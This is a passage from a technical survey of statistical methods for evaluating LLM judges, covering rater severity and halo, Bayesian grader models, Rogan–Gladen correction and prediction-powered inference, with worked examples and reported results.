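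Severity also varied with the essays and sometimes with the rubric's wording. On two of the English sets, every judge was harsher towards stronger essays, while on another the pattern mostly reversed. Paraphrasing the rubric barely changed the order of the judges from lenient to strict in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. A severity estimate from one rubric or set of essays may therefore be wrong for another. Sunkavalli had predicted that the version changes would shift severity without affecting agreement with people, which would make the shift hard to notice, but agreement also moved in four of the five version changes.

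Halo is a different rater effect, in which an overall impression of an essay influences the grades for separate criteria. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between a judge's criterion grades after removing what the Rasch model predicts. It averaged 0.26 across the 12 judges. With five criteria, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.26, or about 2, so the five grades carry about as much information as two or three independent ones. Treating them as independent would make an interval too narrow, which Sunkavalli avoided by resampling whole essays.

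The audit did not settle whether judges show more halo than people. The pre-registered comparison suggested they did, but it used different essays and criteria for judges and people. A later check on the same English essays reversed the result. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on another, compared with 0.36 to 0.59 for the human raters. Grading each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo of six cheaper judges.

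### A regression with a term for each grader

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put rater effects into a more general framework. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use Bayesian generalized linear models, which are regressions adapted to different kinds of outcome. For a graded scale, the model is

log [ P(score ≤ j) / P(score > j) ] = cⱼ − φ,

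φ = β₀ + β(grader) + β(model) + β(grader × model) + β(item) + β(grader × item).

The cutpoints cⱼ divide the latent scale into grades, and φ is where one grader places one answer on that scale. This is the graded response model with every discrimination set to 1 and the same cutpoints for all graders. The grader term is leniency, or severity with the sign reversed. The grader-by-model term can show self-preference, and the grader-by-item term shows which questions the graders disagree on. An evaluator includes only the terms the data can support, and may add others, such as answer length. Pass/fail grades and pairwise preferences need a binomial version of the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a plain-language summary, also includes counts, such as the number of mistakes in an answer.

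The analysis gives a posterior and a credible interval for every term. Suppose the judge's term is 0.8 lower than the human's. If a person would give an answer at least 7 out of 10 half the time, the judge would do so 31% of the time. The same fit gives the difference between two answering models, so the evaluator can study the judge and rank the models in one analysis. The equation does not treat the human grader as correct, however. The intercept β₀ averages over all the graders, so to get an interval for the score that people would give, the evaluator must simulate grades with the grader term set to the human value.

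When there are many graders, Dubois and colleagues treat each grader's term as a draw from a normal distribution for its type, human or LLM. This hierarchical structure pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for the type, which is called partial pooling. For example, if the terms for LLM judges have a standard deviation of 0.5, and one judge's own data give an estimate 1.0 above average with a standard error of 0.5, partial pooling moves the estimate halfway back, to 0.5 above average. With only two or three judges, the data provide little information about how much judges vary, so the width of the interval depends largely on the prior for that spread.

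*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) pools data across rubrics instead of judges. Five human-graded answers are too few to estimate how the judge's grades relate to human grades on one rubric, so the method also uses data from other rubrics. It warns users when it estimates that the slope between the two sets of grades is probably below 0.3, because no correction will then fix the judge's grades on that rubric.

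The model can also help explain why graders disagree, while a single statistic measures only how much. In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, was below zero. Alpha rose substantially when the estimated grader terms were removed and the grades were simulated again, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in severity. All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but are not evidence about real judges.

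### Why one judge's verdicts cannot reveal its reliability

All of these models need more than one grader or more than one prompt. Some older reliability statistics can be computed from a single set of verdicts by one judge, without human labels, but Zhu argues that they mostly describe the answers being graded rather than the judge.

The best known is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, for tests with yes/no items. For a judge that marks K checklist elements as present or absent in each answer,

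KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²],

where pⱼ is the share of answers in which the judge finds element j and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that contain one element tend to contain the others too.

Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements. Zhu chose which elements to include in each answer, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its responses were usable. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. An evaluator who took KR-20 as the judge's reliability would therefore rate even a judge that made no mistakes as mediocre.

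The value comes from how Zhu built the answers. Each answer contained a random selection of elements, so the presence of one element barely predicted the presence of another, and the average correlation between elements was 0.098. For ten elements, that correlation implies a coefficient of 10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098), or 0.52, before any judge is involved. The table of verdicts has a row for each answer and a column for each element but no dimension for the judge, so the judge's errors mix with real differences between answers and elements.

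The near-perfect match was partly luck. Randomly scattered errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's real errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it again. The usable data has only 13 questions, and the interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −0.07 to 0.07. Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence that judges with different error rates can have similar coefficients. A judge with a 10% error rate had a coefficient of 0.451 on one set of answers, and a judge with a 20% error rate had 0.457 on a more varied set.

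Zhu found similar problems with two statistics that look like the accuracy of a pass/fail decision. With a pass mark of five elements, the results were:

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Actual share of correct pass/fail decisions | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not the probability that a decision is correct. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a decision would match one based on a much larger checklist, so it treats the choice of these ten elements as a source of error. The real judge scored slightly higher than the perfect one on both statistics.

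Zhu raises the same objection to Choi and colleagues, who take a marginal reliability under 0.7 to mean that a model is fundamentally unfit to judge. Varying the prompt provides information about the judge, but ρ, like the other reliability ratios, falls when the outputs are very similar. The low values for understandability could therefore mean that the judges were poor, that nearly all the responses were understandable, or that a yes/no grade carries little information.

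Zhu proposes measuring the judge without human labels by having it grade the same answers under several paraphrases of its instructions, while keeping the checklist fixed. The evaluator then estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from the answers, from the phrasings and from everything else. Repeating one prompt is not a substitute, because it only tests whether the judge repeats its scores. In a pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores both times, so its test–retest coefficient was 1.000 regardless of its accuracy. In a simulation of a judge that always repeats its scores under a given phrasing, the proposed design still detected the differences between phrasings. However, three phrasings are too few for a precise estimate, as the dependability coefficient ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 in the middle 90% of simulated studies.

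Finding errors that persist under every phrasing requires known correct verdicts. On Zhu's answers, the judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing elements and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so an evaluator would know which lines to rewrite.

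## Correcting a pass rate with the judge's measured error rates

An evaluator who knows how often a judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails answers can calculate the true accuracy from the judged pass rate with one line of algebra. In the worked example, this correction removes the 6-point bias but makes the interval more than three times as wide. For most judges researchers have tested, the human labels used to measure the error rates would have given a narrower interval on their own.

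### From the pass rate back to the accuracy

Let θ be the model's true accuracy, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the correct answers and a share 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so the expected pass rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = Jθ + (1 − q₀),

where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1 is Youden's J. For the judge in the worked example, J is 0.6 and p = 0.6θ + 0.3. The pass rate is 30% for a model that gets everything wrong and 90% for one that gets everything right. Subtracting θ gives the bias:

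bias = (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) − (1 − q₁)θ.

The first term counts wrong passes and the second counts wrong fails. They are equal when θ = (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁). For this judge, that is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Its pass rate is too high when θ is below 75% and too low when θ is above it.

Solving the first equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator,

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p̂ is the observed pass rate. In the worked example it is (0.66 − 0.30)/0.60, or 60%.

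The estimator comes from disease screening. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The rapid test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969 in a separate validation study, so the corrected figure is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV.

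### Three sources of variance

The same problem arises with judges, because the evaluator has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity as well as the pass rate. The delta method combines the errors in these three estimates by treating the estimator as linear near the observed values, so an error in one input changes θ̂ by that error times the input's slope. The slopes are 1/J for the pass rate, (1 − θ)/J for the specificity and −θ/J for the sensitivity. In the worked example, overestimating the pass rate by 1 point raises θ̂ by 1.67 points. Overestimating the specificity by 1 point raises it by 0.67 points, and overestimating the sensitivity by 1 point lowers it by 1 point.

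Each input is a proportion, with the usual variance. If the three errors are independent, their variances add after multiplication by the squared slopes:

Var(θ̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J².

Here n is the number of answers in the test set, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the calibration set. With 200 labelled answers, of which 120 are correct and 80 incorrect, the terms are:

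| Source of error | Term in the brackets |
|---|---|
| Pass rate, from 1,000 judged answers | 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000 = 0.00022 |
| Specificity, from 80 incorrect answers | 0.4² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 80 = 0.00042 |
| Sensitivity, from 120 correct answers | 0.6² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 120 = 0.00027 |

The variance terms add up to 0.00091. Dividing by 0.6² gives 0.0025, so the standard error is 5.0 points and the interval is 60% plus or minus 9.9 points. About three quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set, so grading an unlimited number of answers with the judge would narrow the interval only to plus or minus 8.6 points.

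Dividing by J² undoes the judge's compression of the scale. As accuracy goes from 0% to 100%, this judge's pass rate changes by only 60 points, so the correction multiplies both differences and errors by 1/0.6.

Rogan and Gladen also gave a simpler formula for known error rates, which keeps only the first term. Applying it here would give plus or minus 4.9 points, half the correct width. Before LLM judges became common, *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2022) used the same correction for any automatic metric that labels a text adequate or inadequate. The paper calculates that a metric with 70% accuracy and 1,000 ratings per system could distinguish two systems only if they differed by about 10 points. A perfect metric would need a difference of about 4 points. These figures match the first term alone, so they assume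 known error rates. For estimated error rates, the paper uses a Bayesian version that averages over their plausible values.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. When they come in groups, a bootstrap can resample the groups and the error rates together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a judge that decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The judge had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each of 10,000 rounds drew 82 papers with replacement, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, and applied the correction.

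### Small samples and impossible estimates

If a judge fails all 20 of the incorrect answers in a small calibration set, its estimated specificity is 1 and the variance term for specificity is zero, even though 20 answers are too few to show that the judge never passes an incorrect one. The same fault gives the normal interval zero width after 30 passes out of 30.

In 2014, Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published a remedy that Lee and colleagues adopted for LLM judges. It adds one success and one failure to the counts for sensitivity and for specificity, and about two of each to the counts for the judged answers. Specificity in the small set becomes 21/22, so its variance is no longer zero. The method also shifts the centre of the interval slightly. In the worked example, sensitivity becomes 109/122, specificity becomes 57/82, and the interval runs from 49.7% to 69.9%.

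Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, tested the remedy on about a million simulated data sets from 1,000 settings. Rogan and Gladen's original interval covered the true share less than 95% of the time in at least three quarters of the settings. The Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian interval both had coverage close to 95%. Hársfalvi (2025), in *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis*, reran the comparison on the same settings but found that the Bayesian interval's coverage was below 93% in 7.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for Lang–Reiczigel. Hársfalvi, whose supervisor was Reiczigel, also proposed a likelihood-based interval with similar coverage. It is usually shorter when the true share is below 20% or above 80%, so it would suit very weak or very strong models.

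The corrected estimate is negative when the pass rate is below 1 − q₀ and exceeds 100% when the pass rate is above q₁. For the judge in the worked example, those limits are 30% and 90%. Software normally truncates the estimate and the interval at 0 and 100%, which Flor and colleagues had to do for 4% of their data sets. Chance can push a pass rate slightly past a limit if the true accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. A pass rate far outside the limits suggests that the error rates were measured on answers unlike the ones in the test. Flor and colleagues advise finding the cause before applying the correction in that case.

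### Coverage in simulations and on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The corrected interval's coverage stayed close to 95% at all 21 true accuracies, including those that the uncorrected interval almost always missed.

They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt. GPT-4.1 mini judged the same pairs. In each of 100 trials, a random 10% of the pairs formed the calibration set and the rest the test set. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials. Coverage above 95% is probably to be expected, because each test set contained most of the votes that defined the true win rate. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, while the closest pairs of models differed by only about 6 points.

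Intervals this wide make rankings unstable. Lee and colleagues counted how often the estimated win rates put all six models in the same order as the human votes:

| Judge | Share of pairs used for calibration | Raw win rates | Corrected win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

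The correction helped with the first two judges, whose biases changed the order of the win rates. GPT-4.1's raw win rates were already nearly in the right order, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise.

Epidemiologists knew about this trade-off. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one. In the worked example, the raw score is typically off by 6.2 points, almost all of it bias, and the corrected score by 5.0. With fewer than about 120 labels, the corrected score would be further off than the raw one, but its interval would still contain the true pass rate more reliably.

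### Choosing which answers to label

The variance formula shows how best to divide a fixed number of labels between correct and incorrect answers. The calibration error is smallest when

m₁ : m₀ = θ√(q₁(1 − q₁)) : (1 − θ)√(q₀(1 − q₀)).

More labels should go to the kind of answer that is more common and on which the judge is less predictable. Because θ is unknown at this stage, Lee and colleagues use an approximation based on the pass rate:

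m₀ ≈ (1/p̂ − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)] × m₁.

They estimate the judge's error rates from a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then use those estimates to divide the remaining labels between the two groups. In simulations, this gave shorter intervals than labeling equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

Dividing the labels by this rule can be negligibly better than labelling answers at random. In the worked example, the rule gives 106 correct and 94 incorrect answers instead of 120 and 80, which narrows the interval from plus or minus 9.9 points to 9.7. The division matters more when a judge makes nearly all its mistakes on incorrect answers. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.6, and the model is right 80% of the time. A random sample of 200 answers would include about 40 incorrect ones. Raising that number to 110, the best division,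 reduces the part of the standard error due to calibration from 2.8 points to 2.1.

Those 110 incorrect answers are hard to find because a person has to grade each answer to know whether it is incorrect. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this screening takes extra labels. Here people would have to grade about 550 answers to find 110 incorrect ones, and using all 550 labels for calibration would reduce the error further.

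Using answers that people have already graded as the calibration set avoids the screening. The set doesn't need the same share of correct answers as the test, because sensitivity is measured only on correct answers and specificity only on incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues simulated a test with 50% accuracy and calibration sets with accuracies from 25% to 75%. The corrected score stayed unbiased, unlike the estimate from prediction-powered inference. However, the correction requires the judge to have the same error rates on the calibration set and the test, which may not hold if the graded answers came from another model.

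### When human labels alone do better

The 200 human labels are also a random sample of the model's answers, so the evaluator could report the share that people marked correct. That estimate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 points, and an interval of plus or minus 6.8 points. The corrected judge estimate has an interval of plus or minus 9.9 points with 1,000 judged answers and 8.6 with an unlimited number, so in the worked example the evaluator would do better to use the human labels alone.

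Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. Suppose the judge grades an unlimited number of answers and people label m answers chosen at random. About θm of those are correct and (1 − θ)m are incorrect. Substituting these numbers into the variance formula and comparing the result with θ(1 − θ)/m gives the condition

[ (1 − θ) q₀(1 − q₀) + θ q₁(1 − q₁) ] / J² < θ(1 − θ).

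The number of labels cancels, so in large samples, adding labels does not change which method is better. For the judge in the worked example, the left side is 0.38 and the right side is 0.24. The corrected pass rate would therefore need about 320 labels, even with unlimited judging, to match the precision of 200 human labels used directly.

If the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, the condition simplifies to J² > 1 / [1 + 4θ(1 − θ)]. The right side is smallest at a true accuracy of 50%, where J must exceed 0.707 and the judge must be right at least 85.4% of the time. The requirement rises as the model gets better:

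| True accuracy of the model | Judge accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 60% | 85.7% |
| 70% | 86.9% |
| 80% | 89.0% |
| 90% | 92.9% |
| 95% | 95.8% |

A sample of human labels already estimates the pass rate precisely when nearly all the answers are correct, so the judge has to be very accurate to improve on it.

Lee and colleagues estimated the sensitivity and specificity of seven judges on Chatbot Arena pairs that included the model Alpaca-13B. None met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. Disagreement among human voters may partly explain this. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people matched each other's votes only a little over 80% of the time, and a judge can hardly match individual votes much more often than that. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini met the condition when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

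Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested the correction on multiple-choice questions with known answers, so noisy votes cannot explain their results. Eight models judged one another, making 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each benchmark. Even with unlimited judging and the best division of labels, the correction needed fewer labels than direct grading for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

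Judge accuracy was a poor guide to which pairs would succeed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro correctly, but the correction would have needed four times as many labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5's accuracy was about 81%, so a judge that passed every answer would have been nearly as accurate. When GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, it was right 89% of the time, and the correction needed about a third fewer labels than direct grading.

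The cost of the judge's calls reduces any saving. Under Choi, Kuai and colleagues' cost formula, the corrected estimate costs 37% as much as direct grading when the model has 60% accuracy, the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and a judge call costs a hundredth as much as a human label. If a call costs a tenth as much as a label, the figure rises to 72%.

An evaluator can combine the judge's scores with the labels using prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proved that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

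### Graded scales

For a scale with k grades, a confusion matrix replaces sensitivity and specificity. Each column covers the answers with one human grade and lists how often the judge gives them each grade. Multiplying the matrix by the distribution of human grades gives the distribution of judge grades, so multiplying the judge's distribution by the inverse matrix recovers the human one. With two grades, this gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and the determinant of the matrix is J.

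Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers graded on a six-point scale, with a judge that favoured the middle grades and a calibration set of 200 papers. People would have given 250 papers a "weak accept". The judge gave that grade to 312 on average, and the correction reduced this to 265. The judge's errors at the two ends of the scale cancelled, so its mean grade was 3.55, the same as the true mean to two decimal places, and the corrected mean was 3.57.

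Six grades require estimating 30 error rates instead of two from the calibration set, and a grade that people give to 5% of papers would appear only about ten times among 200. The corrected count of weak accepts varied about five times as much between simulations as the judge's raw count. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades or assuming that the judge is never off by more than a grade or so.

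### When J is close to zero

If J is zero, the judge passes correct and incorrect answers equally often, and the pass rate contains no information about accuracy. The formula then divides by zero. The interval becomes useless well before that point, as the variance formula shows for a model with 60% accuracy, 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels:

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | 95% interval |
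|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | ±4.8 points |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | ±6.5 points |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | ±10.6 points |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | ±17.7 points |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | ±37.3 points |

When J is very low, even these widths are unreliable, because the delta method assumes that the error in the estimated J is small relative to J. With a true J of 0.1 and 200 labels, the estimate would be negative about one time in twelve.

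Fiedler found such a judge in Mistral Large, which had a J of 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, when judging Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 31B, judging the same model, had a J of 0.64 on mathematics answers but only 0.18 on biology answers. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J with its interval and treating every corrected score with caution when J is low. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) also recommends using J to choose a judge, because unlike ordinary accuracy it doesn't depend on how many of the answers are correct.

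The correction can fail when a judge misses nearly all defects, even if it raises few false alarms. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge looked for defects in the work of AI agents that handle transactions. It flagged nothing in one batch in which people confirmed 23 defects. When the observed share of defects is zero, the numerator of the estimator is the specificity minus 1, which cannot be positive, so the corrected number of defects was also zero. The judge's measured sensitivity of about 0.2 was the share of defect types it caught, but the correction needs the share of individual defective turns it caught. If that share had also been 0.2, the judge would have been expected to flag four or five of the 23 defects.

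## Combining many judge grades with a few human labels

In the worked example, the interval was plus or minus 6.8 points with human labels alone and 9.9 with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same data as the correction and gives 6.5, or 5.6 after one adjustment. With pass/fail grades, no unbiased method can give a narrower interval than the adjusted version unless the evaluator has information about the answers beyond the judge's verdicts. But the judge's grades replace only some of the human labels, often fewer than half.

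### Subtracting the judge's mean error

PPI starts with the judge's average grade on the test set, here 66%. It then measures the judge's mean error on the calibration set. In a typical sample, people pass 120 of the 200 answers. The judge passes 108 of those 120 and 24 of the other 80, or 132 in all, so its mean error is 12/200, or 6 points. Subtracting the error from the average gives 60%. In symbols,

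θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (ŷⱼ − yⱼ),

where p̂ is the judge's average on the test set, ŷⱼ and yⱼ are the judge's grade and the human label for calibration answer j, and m is the number of calibration answers.

This estimate is unbiased. Let p be the judge's average grade over all answers of this kind and θ the average human grade over the same answers. If both sets are random samples of those answers, then over repeated samples the first term averages p and the second averages p − θ, so their difference averages θ. This holds for any judge, even one that is lenient, inconsistent or biased towards long answers. However, the labelled answers must be a random sample from the same population as the test set, so using labels left over from another model may bias the estimate.

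The two sets are independent, so their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = Var(ŷ)/n + Var(ŷ − y)/m.

With n = 1,000, the first term is 0.2244/1,000, or 0.00022. The judge and the human labels disagree on 18% of answers, so the variance of the judge's error is 0.18 − 0.06², or 0.1764, and the second term is 0.1764/200, or 0.00088. The two terms add up to a variance of 0.0011, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval of plus or minus 6.5 points. An estimate from the human labels alone has a variance of 0.24/200, or 0.0012. PPI's variance is smaller because the judge's errors vary less than the human grades do.

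The proof and the formula also apply to grades that aren't pass/fail. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 essays an average of 7.2 out of 10, and its grades on the 200 essays that humans also graded are 0.8 points too high on average. The PPI estimate is then 6.4. If the standard deviation is 1.8 for the judge's grades and 1.5 for its errors, the interval is plus or minus 0.24 points. A confusion matrix for the same scale would require 90 error rates.

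### How much weight to give the judge

PPI can give a wider interval than the human labels alone. If the judge in the worked example graded a model whose accuracy was 90%, the judge's errors would have a variance of 0.116, while the human grades would have a variance of 0.09. The PPI interval would be plus or minus 5.2 points, compared with 4.2 for the labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight λ, a step they call power tuning:

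θ̂(λ) = ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂_cal).

Here ȳ is the average human grade on the calibration set and p̂_cal is the judge's average grade on the same answers. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 gives the human-only estimate. Every fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate because the difference in brackets is zero on average.

That difference shows whether the calibration set contains easier answers than the test set. Suppose people pass 122 of the 200 labelled answers (61%), while the judge passes 136 of them (68%) and 66% of the test set. The labelled answers were probably a little easier than the rest, so ordinary PPI lowers the estimate by the full 2 points, from 61% to 59%. But some of that 2-point difference is chance error in the judge's grades, so a smaller correction is better. Multiplying the correction by a weight of 0.53 gives an estimate of 59.9%.

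The best weight follows from the variance,

Var(θ̂(λ)) = Var(y)/m − 2λ Cov(y, ŷ)/m + λ² Var(ŷ)(1/n + 1/m),

which is a quadratic in λ with its minimum at

λ* = Cov(y, ŷ) / [(1 + m/n) Var(ŷ)].

For pass/fail grades, the covariance is θ(1 − θ)J, or 0.144 in the worked example. The best weight is 0.144/(1.2 × 0.2244), or 0.53, which gives an interval of plus or minus 5.6 points. For the model with 90% accuracy, the best weight is 0.33 and the interval is plus or minus 3.7 points, so the judge now helps a little.

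In practice the evaluator estimates the weight from the calibration set. This introduces a slight bias, but the bias shrinks as 1/m and the standard error only as 1/√m, so the bias soon becomes negligible by comparison.

### Why Rogan–Gladen comes last

The Rogan–Gladen estimator belongs to the same family when the calibration set is a random sample. On that set, the judge's pass rate equals Ĵȳ + 1 − q̂₀ exactly, where Ĵ and q̂₀ are the estimates of Youden's J and the specificity. Using this to replace q̂₀ in the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

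θ̂ = ȳ + (p̂ − p̂_cal)/Ĵ,

which is a PPI estimate with a weight of 1/Ĵ. The four methods therefore differ only in the weight they give the judge:

| Method | Weight | Interval with 1,000 judged answers | Interval with unlimited judged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Power-tuned PPI | 0.53 (0.64 if unlimited) | ±5.6 points | ±5.3 points |
| Ordinary PPI | 1 | ±6.5 points | ±5.8 points |
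| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | ±9.9 points | ±8.6 points |

The variance is a quadratic function of the weight, so it depends only on how far the weight is from the best one. With 1,000 judged answers, ordinary PPI's weight is 0.47 away and the human-only estimate's is 0.53 away, so their variances are similar. Rogan–Gladen's weight is 1.13 away, so its variance is higher.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proved that ordinary PPI beats Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and the weights explain why. For pass/fail grades, the best weight is n/(n + m) times the difference between the share of passed answers that are correct and the share of failed answers that are correct (82% and 18% in the worked example). This difference can't exceed 1, so neither can the best weight. Rogan–Gladen's weight, 1/J, is at least 1 for any judge better than guessing, so ordinary PPI's weight of 1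 is always closer to the best weight.

### How many labels the judge saves

With unlimited judged answers and the best weight, the variance becomes

Var(θ̂) = (1 − ρ²) Var(y)/m,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human labels. An evaluator can therefore reach the precision of human labels alone with a share ρ² fewer labels. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.144²/(0.24 × 0.2244), or about 39%, so 123 labels would do the work of 200. With only 1,000 judged answers it would take 132. The saving doesn't grow much beyond that, because more judging cannot reduce the part of the human grades that the judge fails to predict.

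By the same algebra, if judging is unlimited and the items for human labeling are chosen at random, the variance of Rogan–Gladen is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that of human labels alone. It therefore reduces the variance only if ρ² is above one half, which is equivalent to Lee and colleagues' condition from the previous section. With power-tuned PPI, any nonzero correlation saves some labels.

A judge that often agrees with people may not reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a judge passes 90% of answers at random, and the model is right 90% of the time. The judge agrees with people on 82% of answers, as often as the judge in the worked example, and its average is exactly right. But its grades have zero correlation with the human labels, so using them doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. The evaluator can't rely on the judge's average alone either, because the evaluator needs human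 labels to check that it is unbiased.

Youden's J is a better guide than agreement. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for pass/fail grades and any judge better than guessing

4θ(1 − θ)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ J.

In the worked example, the bounds on the saving are 35% and 60%. In the experiments, the true saving was usually much closer to the lower bound, so the lower bound is a sensible figure for planning.

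### The same estimators from efficiency theory

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* puts these methods into one framework. In a large sample, each estimator behaves like an average of one contribution per answer. The estimator's influence function gives these contributions, and its variance determines the width of the interval. The efficient influence function has the smallest variance, so an estimator that has it can be made more precise only with further assumptions or data.

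The efficient estimator replaces each judge grade with the average human grade of the labelled answers that received it. In the worked example, a pass becomes 0.82 and a fail becomes 0.18. Averaging these values over the judged answers gives 0.66 × 0.82 + 0.34 × 0.18, or 60%. The estimator then adds the mean remaining error on the labelled answers, which is zero here because the two averages come from the same labels.

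Ordinary PPI uses the judge's grades unchanged, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Power-tuned PPI multiplies the grades by a constant, which amounts to fitting a straight line from judge grades to human grades. With only two possible judge grades, a straight line can exactly match the average human grade for each, so power-tuned PPI is as precise as the efficient estimator in large samples. So is a maximum likelihood fit of the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity together. Rogan–Gladen uses the same error rates as that fit but is less precise because it ignores the share of calibration answers that people passed, which is direct evidence about the accuracy.

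The paper's simulations used 2,000 answers, judges with sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8, and human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the answers. All the corrected intervals had coverage close to or above the intended 90%. When the two error rates were equal, power-tuned intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. Under the paper's variance formulas, gaps that large occur mainly for models with very low or very high accuracy, and the gap in the worked example is only 14%. For the weakest judge, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as power-tuned ones, and with 20 labels the Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased.

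A straight line may fit badly on a graded scale. In another simulation, the judge always put answers in the right one of three categories, and the human scores in those categories averaged 1, 2 and a third value between 3 and 9. When the third value was 3, the line fit exactly and all the corrected intervals were equally wide. As the third value rose, power-tuned PPI still had the right coverage, but estimating a separate human average for each category gave narrower intervals. An evaluator with a coarse scale and enough labels in each grade can also estimate a separate average for each grade.

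The win-rate results are less encouraging about the judges themselves. The data were votes from Chatbot Arena on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random 10% of the votes served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean widths of the 90% intervals were:

| Method | Mean interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
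| Power-tuned PPI, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 27–30 points | close to 90% |
| Ordinary PPI | 35–44 points | slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points | 100% |

By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the widths give no evidence that the judges saved any labels. The judges' estimated values of J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, which imply a saving of only 2% to 22% even with unlimited judging. Estimating a weight from so few votes can cancel a gain that small.

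### A judge no better than the model it grades

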